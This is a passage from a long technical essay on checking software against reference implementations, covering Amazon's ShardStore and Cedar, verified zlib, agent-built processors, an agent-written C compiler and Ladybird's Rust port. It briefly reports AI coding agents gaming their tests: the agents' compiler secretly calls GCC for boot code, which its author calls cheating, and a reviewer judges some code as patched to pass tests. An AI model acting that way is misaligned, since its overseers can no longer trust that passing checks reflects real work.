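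By 2021, engineers without a background in formal methods had been the last to edit 18% of the lines in the models and checks, and according to the slides, a third of the engineers had written their own models or checks. All Things Distributed, Amazon's own account, adds that by 2023 the method was still in use after new engineers had joined, and was applied to every code change.

### A cache that was too large

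The random tests missed at least one bug that they should have caught. An engineer had added a cache to part of ShardStore to keep copies of recently used data in memory. All the tests made this cache so large that they almost never ran the code that fetches data missing from it. A later change introduced a bug in that code, and the tests found it only after the team made the cache smaller.

A person had already found the bug in an ordinary review of ShardStore's code. Reading the model wouldn't have revealed it, because the model is a hash table and has no cache. The team now measures coverage to find parts of ShardStore that the tests don't reach.

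The models deliberately leave out speed and availability, which Amazon checks with load tests and gradual releases. They also leave out what happens when memory or disk space runs out. ShardStore needs extra space for its index, checksums and alignment, and the amount depends on details that the hash table doesn't have. If a test fills the disk, engineers can't tell from the model whether ShardStore is wasting space or the test simply stored too much. In 2021, the models were also incomplete for some of the control operations for managing S3's storage machines, and the team was still working on checks for the code that reads messages and routes requests.

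### From one component to all of S3

Amazon has since applied the idea to the interface that customers use. In *High Fidelity Models for Large Scale Stateful Services*, Jaber, Jin and colleagues (2026) describe an executable model of S3's 96-operation programming interface. They wrote it in Java so that most of S3's engineers could read and extend it. The model runs in memory, handles one request at a time, and is not optimized for speed.

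The S3 team considered using an older version of S3 as the reference, just as most engineers in Google's survey compared new code with an older version. But two correct versions can give different answers. If a request names a bucket (a customer's container for files) that doesn't exist and also contains an invalid part number, S3 may report either mistake. The model therefore returns every acceptable error. Customers' programs may depend on the error they usually get, so the testing tool identifies which error each version of S3 returns and reports any change.

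The model takes some values from the program under test, including the date and the tag that identifies a stored file's contents. The crash tests similarly rely on ShardStore's receipts.

Jaber and colleagues also replaced random testing with a systematic search. They group inputs that should lead to the same behaviour, such as invalid bucket names, into categories and test combinations of those categories. In a simplified version of the operation that retrieves a file, six yes-or-no conditions give 64 combinations. Only 21 are possible because, for example, a file can't exist in a nonexistent bucket. The real operation has around 10^25 combinations, so engineers choose groups of related features to test together.

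In a comparison, 28,457 random requests covered only 9,040 different combinations. Random testing therefore repeated many combinations, but the comparison doesn't show how many bugs either method would find. Two requests in the same category can also run different code inside S3, for instance if only one request's data is in a cache. The model doesn't distinguish between them, so engineers add categories by hand when they know the code behaves differently.

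By 2026, the tool had stopped 372 departures from the model across three projects, and engineers rated 46 of them as severe. Almost half came from S3 Express One Zone, a faster version of S3 that Amazon launched in 2023. Its developers had struggled to work out S3's full behaviour from the existing program, so they used the model as a guide while writing the new one.

In *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS*, Brooker and Desai call ShardStore the company's most notable use of such lightweight methods. They consider full proofs worth the extra effort for software that controls access, as with Amazon's authorization language Cedar. They also expect AI assistants to help more developers write specifications.

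## An authorization language: Cedar's model in Lean and its production code in Rust

Cedar is an open-source language for writing rules about who may do what in an application. The application sends Cedar a request that names a principal (usually a user), an action and a resource, and Cedar returns allow or deny. A mistake in software that controls access can let a stranger read private files, so Amazon's engineers went further than they had with ShardStore and proved theorems about the reference implementation itself.

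Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024), in *How We Built Cedar*, use a to-do-list application as their example. One of its policies lets users do anything with the lists they own:

```
permit(principal, action, resource)
when { resource has owner && resource.owner == principal };
```

Another policy lets people read a list if they are among its readers or editors. A third begins with `forbid` instead of `permit` and stops interns from creating lists.

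### The authorizer in Lean

The team wrote the reference, which it calls a model, in Lean, which serves for ordinary programs as well as proofs. One function, the authorizer, makes every decision. With shorter variable names, and without the list of policies that it returns with each decision, it looks like this:

```lean
def isAuthorized (r : Request) (data : Entities) (ps : Policies) : Decision :=
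  let forbids := satisfiedPolicies .forbid ps r data
  let permits := satisfiedPolicies .permit ps r data
  if forbids.isEmpty && !permits.isEmpty then .allow else .deny
```

The `let` lines collect the forbid policies and the permit policies that the request satisfies. If the request satisfies no forbids and at least one permit, the decision is allow. Otherwise it is deny. Suppose an intern owns a shopping list. The intern's request to read it satisfies the ownership policy and no forbid, so Cedar allows it. A request to create another list satisfies the forbid policy about interns, so Cedar denies it even if another policy permits it.

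Someone who read only these lines could still be surprised by how Cedar handles errors. `satisfiedPolicies` relies on the evaluator, a separate part of the model that works out whether a policy's conditions hold. If evaluating a policy causes an error, Cedar ignores that policy. A developer who misspells `resource.owner` as `resource.pwner` in a forbid policy therefore disables it, and Cedar may allow requests the developer wanted to block. Cedar's documentation highlights this rule. Another component, the validator, can catch the misspelling in advance by checking policies against a schema, the developer's description of the application's users, resources and actions.

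### Proving properties of the model

Cedar's documentation promises that a single satisfied forbid policy is enough for a denial. In Lean, the team stated this promise as a theorem. In the same shortened form, it reads:

```lean
theorem forbid_trumps_permit (r : Request) (data : Entities) (ps : Policies) :
  (∃ p ∈ ps, p.effect = .forbid ∧ satisfied p r data) →
  isAuthorized r data ps = .deny
```

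The second line begins "there is a policy p among ps". The symbol ∧ means "and", and the arrow means "implies". The proof assumes that there is a satisfied forbid policy, replaces `isAuthorized` with its definition, and uses an earlier result to show that the list `forbids` can't be empty. The condition after `if` is therefore false, so the decision is deny.

A careful reader could see this from the function alone, but the team's hardest theorem is much less obvious. It states that if the validator accepts a policy, evaluating that policy on a request that fits the schema never causes a type error, such as asking whether one user is less than another. The model of the validator has 532 lines, and the proof has 4,686. AWS's *Lean Into Verified Software Development* reports that the proof took 18 person-days.

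Trying to write the proofs exposed four bugs. One was that the validator could run forever on some inputs, which was discovered because Lean requires a proof that a recursive function always finishes. The other three were found during the proof about type errors.

Proving these theorems checks the model against short statements that a person can judge separately, but it can't reveal a mistake that no statement covers. Most of the references for processors, matrices or pixels haven't had this kind of check.

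The Lean models and their proofs take a lot of work. A newer part of Cedar answers questions about whole sets of policies, such as whether two sets allow exactly the same requests. *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) reports 158 hours on the 2,239-line model of this part and 505 hours on its 21,747 lines of proof. Amazon runs a Rust version and tests it against the Lean version every day. The proofs caught subtle bugs in the code that simplifies formulas, but every new language feature requires more proofs. When Cedar gained dates and durations, updating the core model and its proofs took 26 person-days, and extending the newer part took eight. Some of that work went into resolving ambiguities in the written proposal.

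### A hundred million comparisons a night

Customers run a separate program that the team wrote by hand in Rust, not the Lean model. Disselkoen and colleagues considered deploying the Lean code itself, which compiles to C, but few programmers know Lean, it lacks useful libraries, and faults in the generated C would have been hard to trace. They also considered proving the Rust code correct, but the available tools couldn't handle enough of Rust.

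They therefore use differential testing, with the model as the reference. Each test input consists of policies, data about users and resources, and a request. In 2024, the team ran each kind of test for six hours a day. Käldström (2026), in *Verifying Cedar Policy’s correctness with property-based and differential response testing*, describes nightly runs of about 12 hours, and Pant (2026), in *Your Code Has Bugs. Lean4 Has Proofs*, reports about 100 million tests a night. The team doesn't release a version until the tests pass, and a new feature stays experimental until it has a Lean model. The team has also saved millions of useful test cases, which according to Käldström made it feasible to write another version of the authorizer in Go.

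A simple reference doesn't have to be slow. In these tests the Lean model takes a median of 6 microseconds per input, compared with 10 for the Rust code. Many of the tests contain only one policy, so they don't show which version would be faster with thousands.

The choice of language greatly affected how fast the model ran. The team's first model was in Dafny, another language for verified programs. Shah (2024), in *A Lean Formalization of Cedar*, measured about 3,300 microseconds per test for the Dafny model and 4 or 5 for the Lean one. At those speeds, running 100 million tests on a single processor would take almost four days with the Dafny model and about eight minutes with the Lean model.

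### How much shorter the model is

Disselkoen and colleagues counted these lines of code:

| Part | Lean model | Lean proofs | Rust product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets and maps | 244 | 681 | none |
| Evaluator and authorizer | 897 | 347 | 4,877 |
| Validator | 532 | 4,686 | 6,702 |
| Parser | none | none | 4,114 |
| Total | 1,673 | 5,714 | 15,693 |

By total line count, the Lean model is about one-ninth the size of the Rust code, but the Rust total includes the parser, which turns policy text into a data structure and has no counterpart in Lean. Without the parser, the Rust code is about seven times the size of the model. Some of the remaining difference comes from code that produces helpful error messages. AWS gives a much larger figure of 24,915 lines of Rust, but that count includes tests.

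The model's 1,673 lines show how Cedar reaches a decision and which policies the validator accepts. Someone still has to read the theorems, but not their proofs, because Lean checks those. The model doesn't cover the parser or another 31,391 lines of Rust that the paper lists outside these components.

### Twenty-five bugs

By 2024, the whole process had found 25 bugs:

| Method | Where the bugs were | Bugs |
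|---|---|---|
| Writing proofs | validator | 4 |
| Comparing Rust with the model | evaluator and authorizer | 6 |
| Comparing Rust with the model | validator | 4 |
| Testing other properties of the Rust code | parser | 6 |
| Testing other properties of the Rust code | formatter | 2 |
| Testing other properties of the Rust code | validator | 3 |

Tests that didn't use the model found 11 bugs, one more than the comparison did. Most of these are round-trip tests, which generate a policy, print it as text, parse the text and check that the result is the original policy. This is how the team tests the parser without a reference. The three validator bugs in the last row violated the property about type errors, and the tests found them before the team finished proving that property.

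Disselkoen and colleagues report ten disagreements between the model and the Rust code. They say the Rust code was wrong in two and the model was wrong in one. For the other seven, they report only that the two versions differed. Some of those differences concerned questions nobody had settled, and in two cases the versions used different names for the same functions.

An early, unreleased version of Cedar had a function that returned the length of a string, but the model and the production code measured length differently. The word "café", typed with an ordinary e followed by a separate accent mark, has four visible characters, five code points (the units that the Unicode standard numbers) and six bytes in the common UTF-8 encoding. A policy that accepted names of up to five units would accept this one if it counted characters or code points, and reject it if it counted bytes. Either implementation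 would look reasonable to a reviewer who saw only that one. The team decided that the function would confuse users more than it helped them, and dropped it.

The mistake in the model was that it rejected `::`, which stands for a run of zeros in an IPv6 address. If the engineers had assumed that the model was always right, they would have broken correct Rust code to match it. The theorem about forbid policies would not have revealed the mistake, because it holds however Cedar parses addresses.

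### Generating policies worth testing

If a program chose policies, users and requests independently at random, most policies would refer to users or attributes that don't exist. Nearly every test would then end in an error and reveal little about how Cedar makes decisions. Cedar's main generator therefore works in order:

1. It invents a schema, for example one in which documents have an owner.
2. It creates users and documents that fit the schema.
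3. It writes policies and requests that refer to those users and documents.

These inputs rarely cause errors, so the team added a second generator whose conditions can contain type errors. The team hoped that the testing tool, which favours inputs that reach new code, would also steer this generator towards valid conditions and make the original generator unnecessary. It didn't, so the team kept both.

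The tests had another weakness that didn't show up in coverage reports. They could reach every line even though many inputs exercised only the error handling. In a typical run of the main generator, 35.5% of the conditions were just the word `true` or `false`, so a third of the policies barely tested the evaluator. The team added a generator that produces expressions of many types, including text and numbers. Only 9.7% of its true-or-false expressions are just `true` or `false`.

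Disselkoen and colleagues also list nine bugs that the tests missed. Three appeared only on inputs that the generators almost never produced. These included the validator's endless loop, which the proof work exposed, and a mistake in the Rust version of `in`, the operation that decides whether a user belongs to a group. Three others involved malformed policies or schemas. The generators build policies as data structures, then print them, so the text is always well formed. The remaining three were in functions that the tests never called.

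A more recent flaw was in CedarJava, which lets Java programs use Cedar, rather than in the Lean model or the Rust code. CedarJava sends each request to the Rust code as JSON. In these requests, an object with the single key `__entity` refers to an entity, such as a user or document. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-55772* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, CedarJava could send ordinary data in a form that the Rust code would parse as such a reference. The entry rates the flaw's severity at 8.8 out of 10. An application could get the wrong decision even if the Lean model and the Rust code agreed on every request they received, because CedarJava had altered the request.

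### Proving the fast version too

Theorems about a model don't cover code that people write from it by hand. Category Labs, which develops the Monad blockchain, proved that every transaction accepted in its model can pay its fee. The C++ code written afterwards had a bug that crashed a test node when a transaction couldn't pay. The engineers concluded that proving the code equivalent to the model would have caught the bug.

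Amazon has such a proof for another program, the engine that controls access to AWS's own services. It makes more than a billion decisions a second. Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues, in *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization*, describe how they spent four years replacing the old Java engine with one that had to behave identically. They first wrote a specification in Dafny, working from the old code and its documentation. One part decides whether a text matches a pattern such as `photo-*.jpg`. Slightly condensed, it works like this:

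```
predicate Matches(p: string, t: string) {
  if p == [] then t == []
  else if p[0] == '*' then
    Matches(p[1..], t) || (t != [] && Matches(p, t[1..]))
  else
    t != [] && (p[0] == '?' || p[0] == t[0]) && Matches(p[1..], t[1..])
}
```

Here `p` is the pattern, `t` is the text, `p[0]` is the pattern's first character, and `p[1..]` is the rest. A star can stand for any run of characters, so the function tries both ending the star here and extending it by one more character of the text. With several stars, the number of attempts can grow exponentially. The fast version uses a loop whose running time grows only with the square of the length. It takes 220 lines, 111 of which exist only for the proof. Dafny's checker confirms that the two versions give the same answer for every pattern and text.

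The team then translated the fast Dafny code into Java with its own compiler, which they tested but did not prove correct. Even with a proof, Amazon wanted people to review the code that would run, so the team designed the compiler to produce Java that the people who ran the old engine could read without learning Dafny.

None of this guaranteed that the specification described the old engine. Early tests on generated inputs found 13 differences between the two. Throughout 2023, the team also ran both engines on real requests, without acting on the new engine's answers, and found seven more mismatches, all caused by errors or gaps in the specification. One occurred because the team had left out milliseconds to keep the specification simple. Suppose a policy allows access before 12:00:00.500 and a request arrives at 12:00:00.200. The old engine allows it. Without milliseconds, both times become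 12:00:00, so the request no longer counts as early enough and the new engine refuses it. The proof couldn't catch this because the new engine did what the specification required.

After eight rounds of corrections, the engines agreed on 10^15 production samples, which is about 12 days of decisions at a billion a second. The comparison could still have missed a rare error. If the samples were independent random draws, an error affecting 3 requests in 10^15 would have a 5% chance of going undetected, and at that rate it would cause a wrong decision about every four days. The proof that the fast code matches the specification also covers requests that nobody has sent yet.

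It also made the code safer to change. The team kept optimizing the engine during the trial and never saw an optimization alter a decision. The new engine went into service in 2024 and was about three times as fast as the old one. Chakarov and colleagues argue that the new engine provides more assurance than Cedar does that the running code matches its specification, because Cedar's Rust code has only been tested against the model.

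### Two bugs in a verified zlib

Proofs of this kind used to take too much work to be practical for most software. ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) reports that the developers of seL4, a verified operating-system kernel, spent about ten times as long on proofs as on design and programming. In the blogger's own experiment, language models took about 20 minutes to prove four demanding properties of one function in a decompressor written in Lean. The models had to change the function to make it easier to reason about, and the decompressor ran ten times slower than the standard tool.

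AI agents have also rewritten zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean. Lean's chief architect, Leo de Moura, presented the result in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026). The main theorem is that decompressing compressed data returns the original, at every compression level, for any data smaller than 1 GiB. Pant gives the proof's length as 32,000 lines.

That theorem is easy to understand, but it doesn't require `compress` to make data smaller. A function that returned its input unchanged would satisfy it if `decompress` did the same. The theorem also covers only data that the library compressed itself, so it doesn't apply to damaged files or files from other programs. The agents proved similar theorems for related formats, and the new code passed zlib's existing tests. The agents then began writing a faster version and proving it equivalent to the readable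 one.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (April 2026) describes an attempt to break the library. The test used an agent running Anthropic's model Claude, with the proofs and documentation removed from the code so that the agent wouldn't know about the verification. Over about 19 hours, the agent's tools ran the code more than 105 million times on generated inputs and found no memory errors in the verified code. The tools looked for crashes and memory faults, so this is weaker evidence that the decompressed data was always right.

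The agent found two bugs outside the proofs, and a 156-byte ZIP file could trigger either of them. One was in the code that reads ZIP archives, which had no proofs. That code didn't check the size stated in the file, so a tiny file with a stated size of several exabytes made the program request that much memory and crash.

The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every Lean program depends on. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved 24 + n, using the extra 24 for its own records. Numbers of this type wrap around at 2^64, so for n = 2^64 − 1 the sum came to 23. The program could then read a file into a space that was far too small and overwrite other memory. The bug affected every version of Lean up to that time. A proof about a Lean program assumes that the runtime works, so no theorem about compression could have revealed the bug. Cedar's customers run the Rust code, so their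 authorization decisions don't depend on Lean's runtime, but the nightly comparison does.

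## Coding agents told to match an existing program: processors, a C compiler and a JavaScript engine

Amazon's engineers had to write Cedar's model before they could compare anything with it. In several 2026 projects, people told coding agents to match a program that already had the right behaviour. The agents wrote processors, a C compiler and part of a web browser from instructions that relied on the existing programs to define most of the required behaviour.

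### A processor from a 219-word request

The chip-design company Verkor gave its agent a 219-word request for a RISC-V processor and let it work for 12 hours. Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) report in *Design Conductor* that the user gave the agent no other instructions. The request specified the 32-bit base instruction set plus multiplication, a five-stage pipeline, an average of at most 1.5 clock cycles per instruction and a clock rate of 1.6 GHz. The overall goal was the highest possible score on CoreMark, a standard benchmark.

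The agent had the RISC-V manuals to look up what each instruction does, which the request didn't cover. It was told to check its processor against Spike, and it built a test that ran a program on its processor and compared the registers and memory accesses with Spike's.

Before it ran any whole programs, the agent wrote a design proposal and had a second agent trace parts of the design by hand. The second agent worked through seven situations for the multiplier, such as two multiplications in a row, and found no critical faults. The first agent then wrote the processor module by module, with separate tests for each.

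The comparison with Spike still exposed a serious fault. A test program contained a jump, `jal`, from address 0x2008 to 0x2020. By the time the processor detected the jump, it had already fetched the instruction at 0x200C. It should have discarded that instruction, `auipc x5`, which adds a constant to its own address and puts the sum in register x5.

| Simulation time | What happened in the processor | What should have happened |
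|---|---|---|
| 85,000 | `jal` reached the execute stage, and the processor chose 0x2020 as the next address | the same |
| 95,000 | `auipc x5` from 0x200C reached the execute stage | the processor discards `auipc` |
| 115,000 | x5 became 0x300C | the next register write puts 0x3224 in x2 |

The test reported only the last row, a write to the wrong register. To find the cause, the agent converted the simulator's record of 403 signals into a table and wrote a Python script to search it. The signal for a taken jump was correct, so the agent looked at what the pipeline did next and found that the logic for discarding instructions didn't work.

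The agent's own design proposal correctly required the pipeline to discard instructions after a jump, but the processor's implementation did not match the proposal. Reviewing the proposal would not have revealed the error.

### What Verkor's tests left out

The finished design reached 1.48 GHz, a little short of the target, and scored 3,261 on CoreMark. Krishna and colleagues compare it to an Intel Celeron laptop chip from 2011. The agent built complete layouts of several alternatives before settling on a pipeline that loses only one cycle when it takes a branch. Verkor stopped the run after a set amount of computation, so these figures aren't necessarily the best the agent could have done.

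The request had to specify the speed requirement, because a processor that takes ten cycles per instruction can match Spike perfectly. Krishna and colleagues found that without the limit of 1.5 cycles per instruction, the agent sometimes produced a processor that was much slower on branches. With the limit, the agent measured speed by dividing the clock cycles in its own simulation by the number of instructions in Spike's record. They conclude that such a request has to be tight and measurable, and that experienced designers still need to guide the agent.

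The only test programs Krishna and colleagues name are CoreMark and MD5, a routine that condenses a file into a short code. They describe no random test programs, interrupts or coverage measurements. Passing two ordinary programs is modest evidence, because the NutShell processor could boot Linux with at least 33 bugs still in it. When the reviewing agent traced the multiplier, it assumed that the cache always had the data the processor needed.

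The report's title calls the processor "Linux-capable", but the report describes no attempt to run Linux. The requested instruction set also leaves out the control registers that Linux uses to handle traps. No one has manufactured the chip. Its layout follows ASAP7, a set of rules that universities use for research, written for an imaginary 7-nanometre factory.

### Hsu's simple processor and its pipelined copy

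Kai-Chieh Hsu, an independent researcher, reached a similar clock rate for much less money. *From Natural Language to a 1.55GHz Verified GDS on ASAP7* describes four runs with Anthropic's Claude models that took 2 hours and 34 minutes in total and would have cost $9.80 at public prices. Hsu's processors are simpler than Verkor's because they have no multiplication instructions.

The agent first wrote a single-cycle processor, which finishes each instruction before it starts the next, like the machine the instruction set describes. It therefore has nothing to discard after a jump and no results to pass between stages. In the second run, the agent wrote a 742-line five-stage pipeline and used the single-cycle processor as its reference. The other two runs reused the pipelined design unchanged and laid it out for ASAP7, at up to 1.55 GHz.

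Hsu's checks form a chain of three layers:

| Layer | Design under test | Reference | What has to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Single-cycle processor | Spike | the number of instructions executed, apart from a constant difference |
| 2 | Pipelined processor | Single-cycle processor | the addresses of completed instructions, in order |
| 3 | Circuit of logic gates after layout | The same processor before layout | the addresses of completed instructions, in order |

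Every layer used the same 40 programs from a public RISC-V test suite, and every design passed all 40. In layer 1, Spike counted 4,991 more instructions than the single-cycle processor on every program. Hsu attributes the difference to how Spike communicates with the computer it runs on.

The constant difference does not certify that the two executed the same sequence of addresses, although Hsu writes that it does. If a processor takes the wrong side of a branch and both sides are six instructions long, the count is the same but six of the addresses are wrong. Forty matching counts make such an error less likely but cannot rule it out.

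Layer 2 is stronger because it compares the addresses themselves. It would have caught Verkor's fault, since 0x200C would have appeared in the pipelined processor's list but not in the reference's. But it doesn't compare the values that instructions compute. In the program `addi`, `add`, `sw` from the comparison of Ibex with Spike, a forgotten wire makes `add` produce 6 instead of 24. The processor still completes the instructions at 0x1000, 0x1004 and 0x1008 in that order, so it would pass both layers 1 and 2.

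The test programs make up for much of this because they check their own results. A test of `add` computes a sum such as 13 + 11, compares it with the expected 24, and branches to a failure routine if the two differ. A wrong value therefore leads to a wrong address, which layer 2 can detect. Some tests also place an instruction directly after the one whose result it needs, so they would probably expose a forgotten wire.

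Most of Hsu's evidence about computed values therefore comes from expected answers written into the test suite, not from Spike or the single-cycle processor. A wrong value that no later test checks, or one that appears only when three or four kinds of instruction interact, could pass all three layers. Spike already provides the register writes, and comparing those as well would close part of this gap.

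Hsu acknowledges that the checks don't formally prove equivalence and that each design comes from a single run. In ten earlier runs, the agent's processor code contained an average of 2.8 bugs, counting only those that were found.

The single-cycle processor served as a reference only for the test program. A person could also have read it to learn what the pipelined version is supposed to do, since it is the kind of design that students learn first, but Hsu doesn't report that anyone did. The human contribution was four specifications of 50 to 100 lines each and two small scripts for starting the runs and adding up the cost. No one intervened between launch and completion.

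### A C compiler with GCC as the known-good comparison

Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, used 16 agents running the company's Claude Opus 4.6 model to write a C compiler in Rust. He reports in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that the agents worked for two weeks without internet access, at a cost of just under $20,000. Their 100,000-line compiler could compile a version of Linux that boots on Intel, Arm and RISC-V processors.

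Each agent ran in a loop, taking up a new task as soon as it finished the last. To avoid duplicating work, an agent claimed a task by writing a small file in a shared folder. This worked well while the agents had hundreds of separate failing tests to choose from. But compiling Linux is one enormous task, so all 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes.

Carlini solved this with GCC, the free compiler that people normally use to build Linux. A new test program compiled most of the Linux source files with GCC and a random selection with the agents' compiler, then checked whether the combined system worked. With eight files, one of which the new compiler translates wrongly, the search might go like this:

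1. Compile files 1 to 4 with GCC and 5 to 8 with the new compiler. The system fails, so the fault is somewhere in 5 to 8.
2. Compile file 5 and file 6 with GCC too. The system works, so the fault is in 5 or 6.
3. Compile only file 5 with the new compiler. The system fails, so the fault is in file 5.

The agents could now search different files and fix different bugs. Later they also had to look for pairs of files that worked separately but failed together.

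This is a looser use of a reference than in the earlier cases. Two correct compilers can translate the same file into quite different machine code, so comparing their output directly would be useless. Carlini's test checked only whether Linux still worked when the new compiler replaced GCC for some of the files. If the new compiler mistranslated a rarely used part of Linux, the system could still start normally and pass the test.

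### What the compiler could not do

The compiler passed 99% of most compiler test suites, including one of GCC's own, and built large programs such as the database PostgreSQL and the video game Doom. But even with every optimization switched on, it produced slower code than GCC with none. Its assembler and linker, which turn compiled code into a finished program, were still unreliable, so Carlini used GCC's for the demonstration.

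The agents' compiler also calls GCC, its reference, to compile the code that starts Linux in an old 16-bit mode on Intel processors. That code has to fit in 32 kilobytes, but the agents' compiler produced more than 60 kilobytes, a problem the agents never solved. Carlini describes the call to GCC as cheating. A test that checks only whether Linux boots can't detect it, because GCC's code is correct.

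Carlini put most of the human effort into the tests. He argues that the program that judges the agents' work has to be nearly perfect, or they will solve the wrong problem. Towards the end, new features kept breaking old ones, so he added a stricter check that prevented agents from submitting changes that broke existing code. He tried hard to remove the remaining limitations but mostly failed.

In a February 2026 review for Modular, Chris Lattner, who started the LLVM compiler project, called the agents' code "a competent textbook implementation" and thought that alone was remarkable. But several design choices looked to him like attempts to pass the tests where a person would have built something more general. He expected the compiler to do poorly on programs unlike those in its test suite, and the bugs users had reported seemed to confirm this.

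Lattner could see this only by reading the compiler. The agents could use GCC to find a mistranslated file, but nobody could use it to tell that the code around the fix was a patch for one test. Carlini had a related worry. He had once worked as a penetration tester, breaking into companies' products to find their flaws, and he was uneasy about programmers releasing software they had never personally verified.

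### Ladybird's JavaScript engine, byte for byte

Ladybird is an open-source web browser being written from scratch. In February 2026 its founder, Andreas Kling, used coding agents to translate part of its JavaScript engine from C++ to Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors. This part turns the text of a JavaScript program into a tree that represents its structure, then turns the tree into bytecode, simple instructions that another part of the engine carries out.

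In *Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI*, Kling (2026) set a much stricter condition than Carlini's, requiring the original and the translation to produce the same tree and the same bytecode, byte for byte. The 25,000-line translation took about two weeks, and Kling estimates that it would have taken several months by hand.

The developers had to change the reference before exact comparison was possible. The C++ compiler stored variable names in an unordered table, so it could number the same variables differently from one run to the next. The comparison would have reported a difference even though both numberings were correct. According to a commit in Ladybird's log, the C++ version now sorts the names alphabetically and always picks the lowest-numbered free register.

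Kling chose what to translate and in what order, and gave the agents hundreds of small prompts. He then had several models look for mistakes in the code. The Rust version passed all 65,359 tests that the C++ version passed, most of them from test262, the standard test suite for JavaScript. Kling also browsed the web with both compilers running side by side. By the end of the month, Ladybird (2026) had made the Rust version the default on every platform.

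The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) was impressed, and commented that having a trusted implementation to compare with makes this kind of work with coding agents much less risky.

The strict condition made the Rust code less readable. To produce the same bytecode, it had to copy even arbitrary choices in the C++ code, such as how registers are assigned. Kling admitted that the result didn't look like the work of an experienced Rust programmer, and planned to tidy it up once the C++ version was gone.

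### Errors that identical output did not reveal

Problems turned up within days, including one with nested brackets such as `(a=(b=(c=(d=0))))`. In JavaScript, an opening bracket can begin either a function or an ordinary expression. The Rust parser first tried to read a function, and when that failed, it went back and read everything inside the bracket again. Each level of nesting doubled the work, so 30 levels could mean about a billion attempts at the innermost bracket. The C++ parser kept a record of where it had already failed, but the agents had left this out. Ladybird's commit log dates the correction to 24 February, the day after Kling's announcement.

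Both parsers built the same tree for such an expression, so comparing the trees could not have exposed the difference. Kling had also found no loss of speed on standard JavaScript benchmarks, but ordinary programs rarely nest brackets deeply.

On 25 February the developers fixed two crashes. One occurred because the engine, which regularly frees memory that appears unused, could free data that the Rust compiler still needed. The Rust code held the data's address in a form that the engine didn't recognize. The other crash occurred when a class contained a certain use of a regular expression, a pattern for searching text.

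The side-by-side mode itself had a more surprising gap. To save time, the engine compiles a function's body only when a program first calls the function. The mode compared the code outside functions but skipped the bodies, which, according to Ladybird's log, "had no comparison at all". Kling had described browsing the web with this mode on as a check of every piece of JavaScript that passed through. But most JavaScript is inside functions, so for most of the code on those pages the mode had checked the tree at best. On 1 March he extended the comparison to function bodies, including those of nested functions.

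The C++ reference contained errors. The developers corrected many in the two weeks before the port, including one that kept Tumblr's feed from loading. Another remained until 8 March and made Volkswagen's German website go blank shortly after it loaded. JavaScript evaluates an expression from left to right, but the compiled code could read a function's argument too late, after another part of the expression had changed it. The Rust compiler had to match the C++ compiler exactly, so it had to repeat this mistake.

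The contributor who fixed it then asked a language model for related test cases, which exposed three more errors, according to another part of Ladybird's log. One affected expressions such as `x + (x = 5)`. If `x` is 1, the answer should be 1 + 5 = 6, but a compiler that reads the first `x` too late gives 5 + 5 = 10. The test cases could expose errors that the comparison couldn't, because their expected answers came from the rules of JavaScript.

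### The reference disappears

On 19 March, less than a month after the port, Kling deleted the C++ parser and the code that compared the two versions. According to Ladybird's March newsletter, the project removed roughly 20,000 lines of C++ in all. The developers could then clean up code that existed only to keep the Rust version compatible with the old one.

Removing the old version makes sense for a translation, because keeping both would have meant making every improvement twice, as the developers did while the two existed side by side. But they can no longer use the old version to check a new change. At the end of March they fixed a crash on empty text that occurred when someone opened Ladybird's GitHub page.

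Reading the C++ version instead of the Rust version would have saved little effort. At 20,000 lines, it was four-fifths the length of the Rust version, whereas ShardStore's models are about one-hundredth the length of the code they specify. The developers understood the C++ version mainly because they had written it and corrected it for years, and much of that knowledge carried over because the translation kept the same structure. A newcomer would have had to study one of the two compilers in full.

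GCC is a more extreme case. It has millions of lines of code, and no one would read them to find out what the agents' 100,000 lines do. It is a good reference because decades of use have exposed most of its errors, which is a reason to trust its output whether or not its code is readable. Someone who knows C already has a fair idea of what a correct C compiler should do, and Carlini's tests are evidence that the new compiler does it on many programs. GCC adds nothing to that person's understanding. If agents matched a large program whose behaviour nobody knew well, the tests could pass just as often, but people would learn only that the two programs agree.

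In June 2026, Ladybird stopped accepting code from outside the project. Kling (2026), in *Changing How We Develop Ladybird*, explained that AI had made it easy to produce a patch that looks like serious work, so a large contribution no longer showed that the contributor had made an effort. The maintainers use AI tools every day. Kling cares that the people who maintain the browser understand each change and take responsibility for it, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

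The project later ran the C++ and Rust versions of its CSS parser, which reads the rules that control a page's appearance, side by side again and deleted the C++ when no differences remained. When the developers replaced the engine that applies those rules, they also built a more lasting reference, a plain evaluator that stores no earlier results. Ladybird's August newsletter calls it "the reference implementation".

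The fast engine recalculates only what a change affects. When a visitor opens a menu, the engine may update a few dozen elements and leave thousands alone. If it wrongly leaves one alone, part of the page will look out of date. The plain evaluator can't make that mistake because it has no old results to reuse. During development, the team recorded visits to real websites, with millions of events each, replayed them and treated any difference in the output as a failure. A similar check for page layout repeats the full calculation whenever the browser reuses a stored result, and stops the program if the two disagree.

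During August, Ladybird's score on StyleBench, which tests how fast a browser updates a page's appearance, rose from about 3.5 to about 83. The new engine was still slower than the conventional approach on many other tasks, so its developers expect to keep optimizing it, and each new shortcut will need the same comparison.

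## GPU kernels written by AI and checked against PyTorch

GPU kernels are programs that run on graphics processing units, chips that carry out thousands of threads at once. The reference for a kernel in a language model may be two lines long, compared with the 20,000 lines of C++ that Ladybird's developers had to match, while the kernel itself takes thousands. *FlashInfer-Bench* (Xing, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) notes that kernels take up most of the time a language model needs to answer, and that most models share a small set of them. One faster kernel can therefore speed up many models.

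Writing such kernels by hand is slow. *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of FlashAttention, a fast kernel for the central operation of the Transformer, the design behind most language models. FlashAttention appeared in 2022, five years after the Transformer. Moving it to Nvidia's Hopper GPUs took two years from their release.

Researchers usually write their models in PyTorch, a Python library in which one line can express a whole matrix operation. When someone wants a fast kernel, the model's code normally already contains a slow, readable version.

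### Attention as a formula and in blocks

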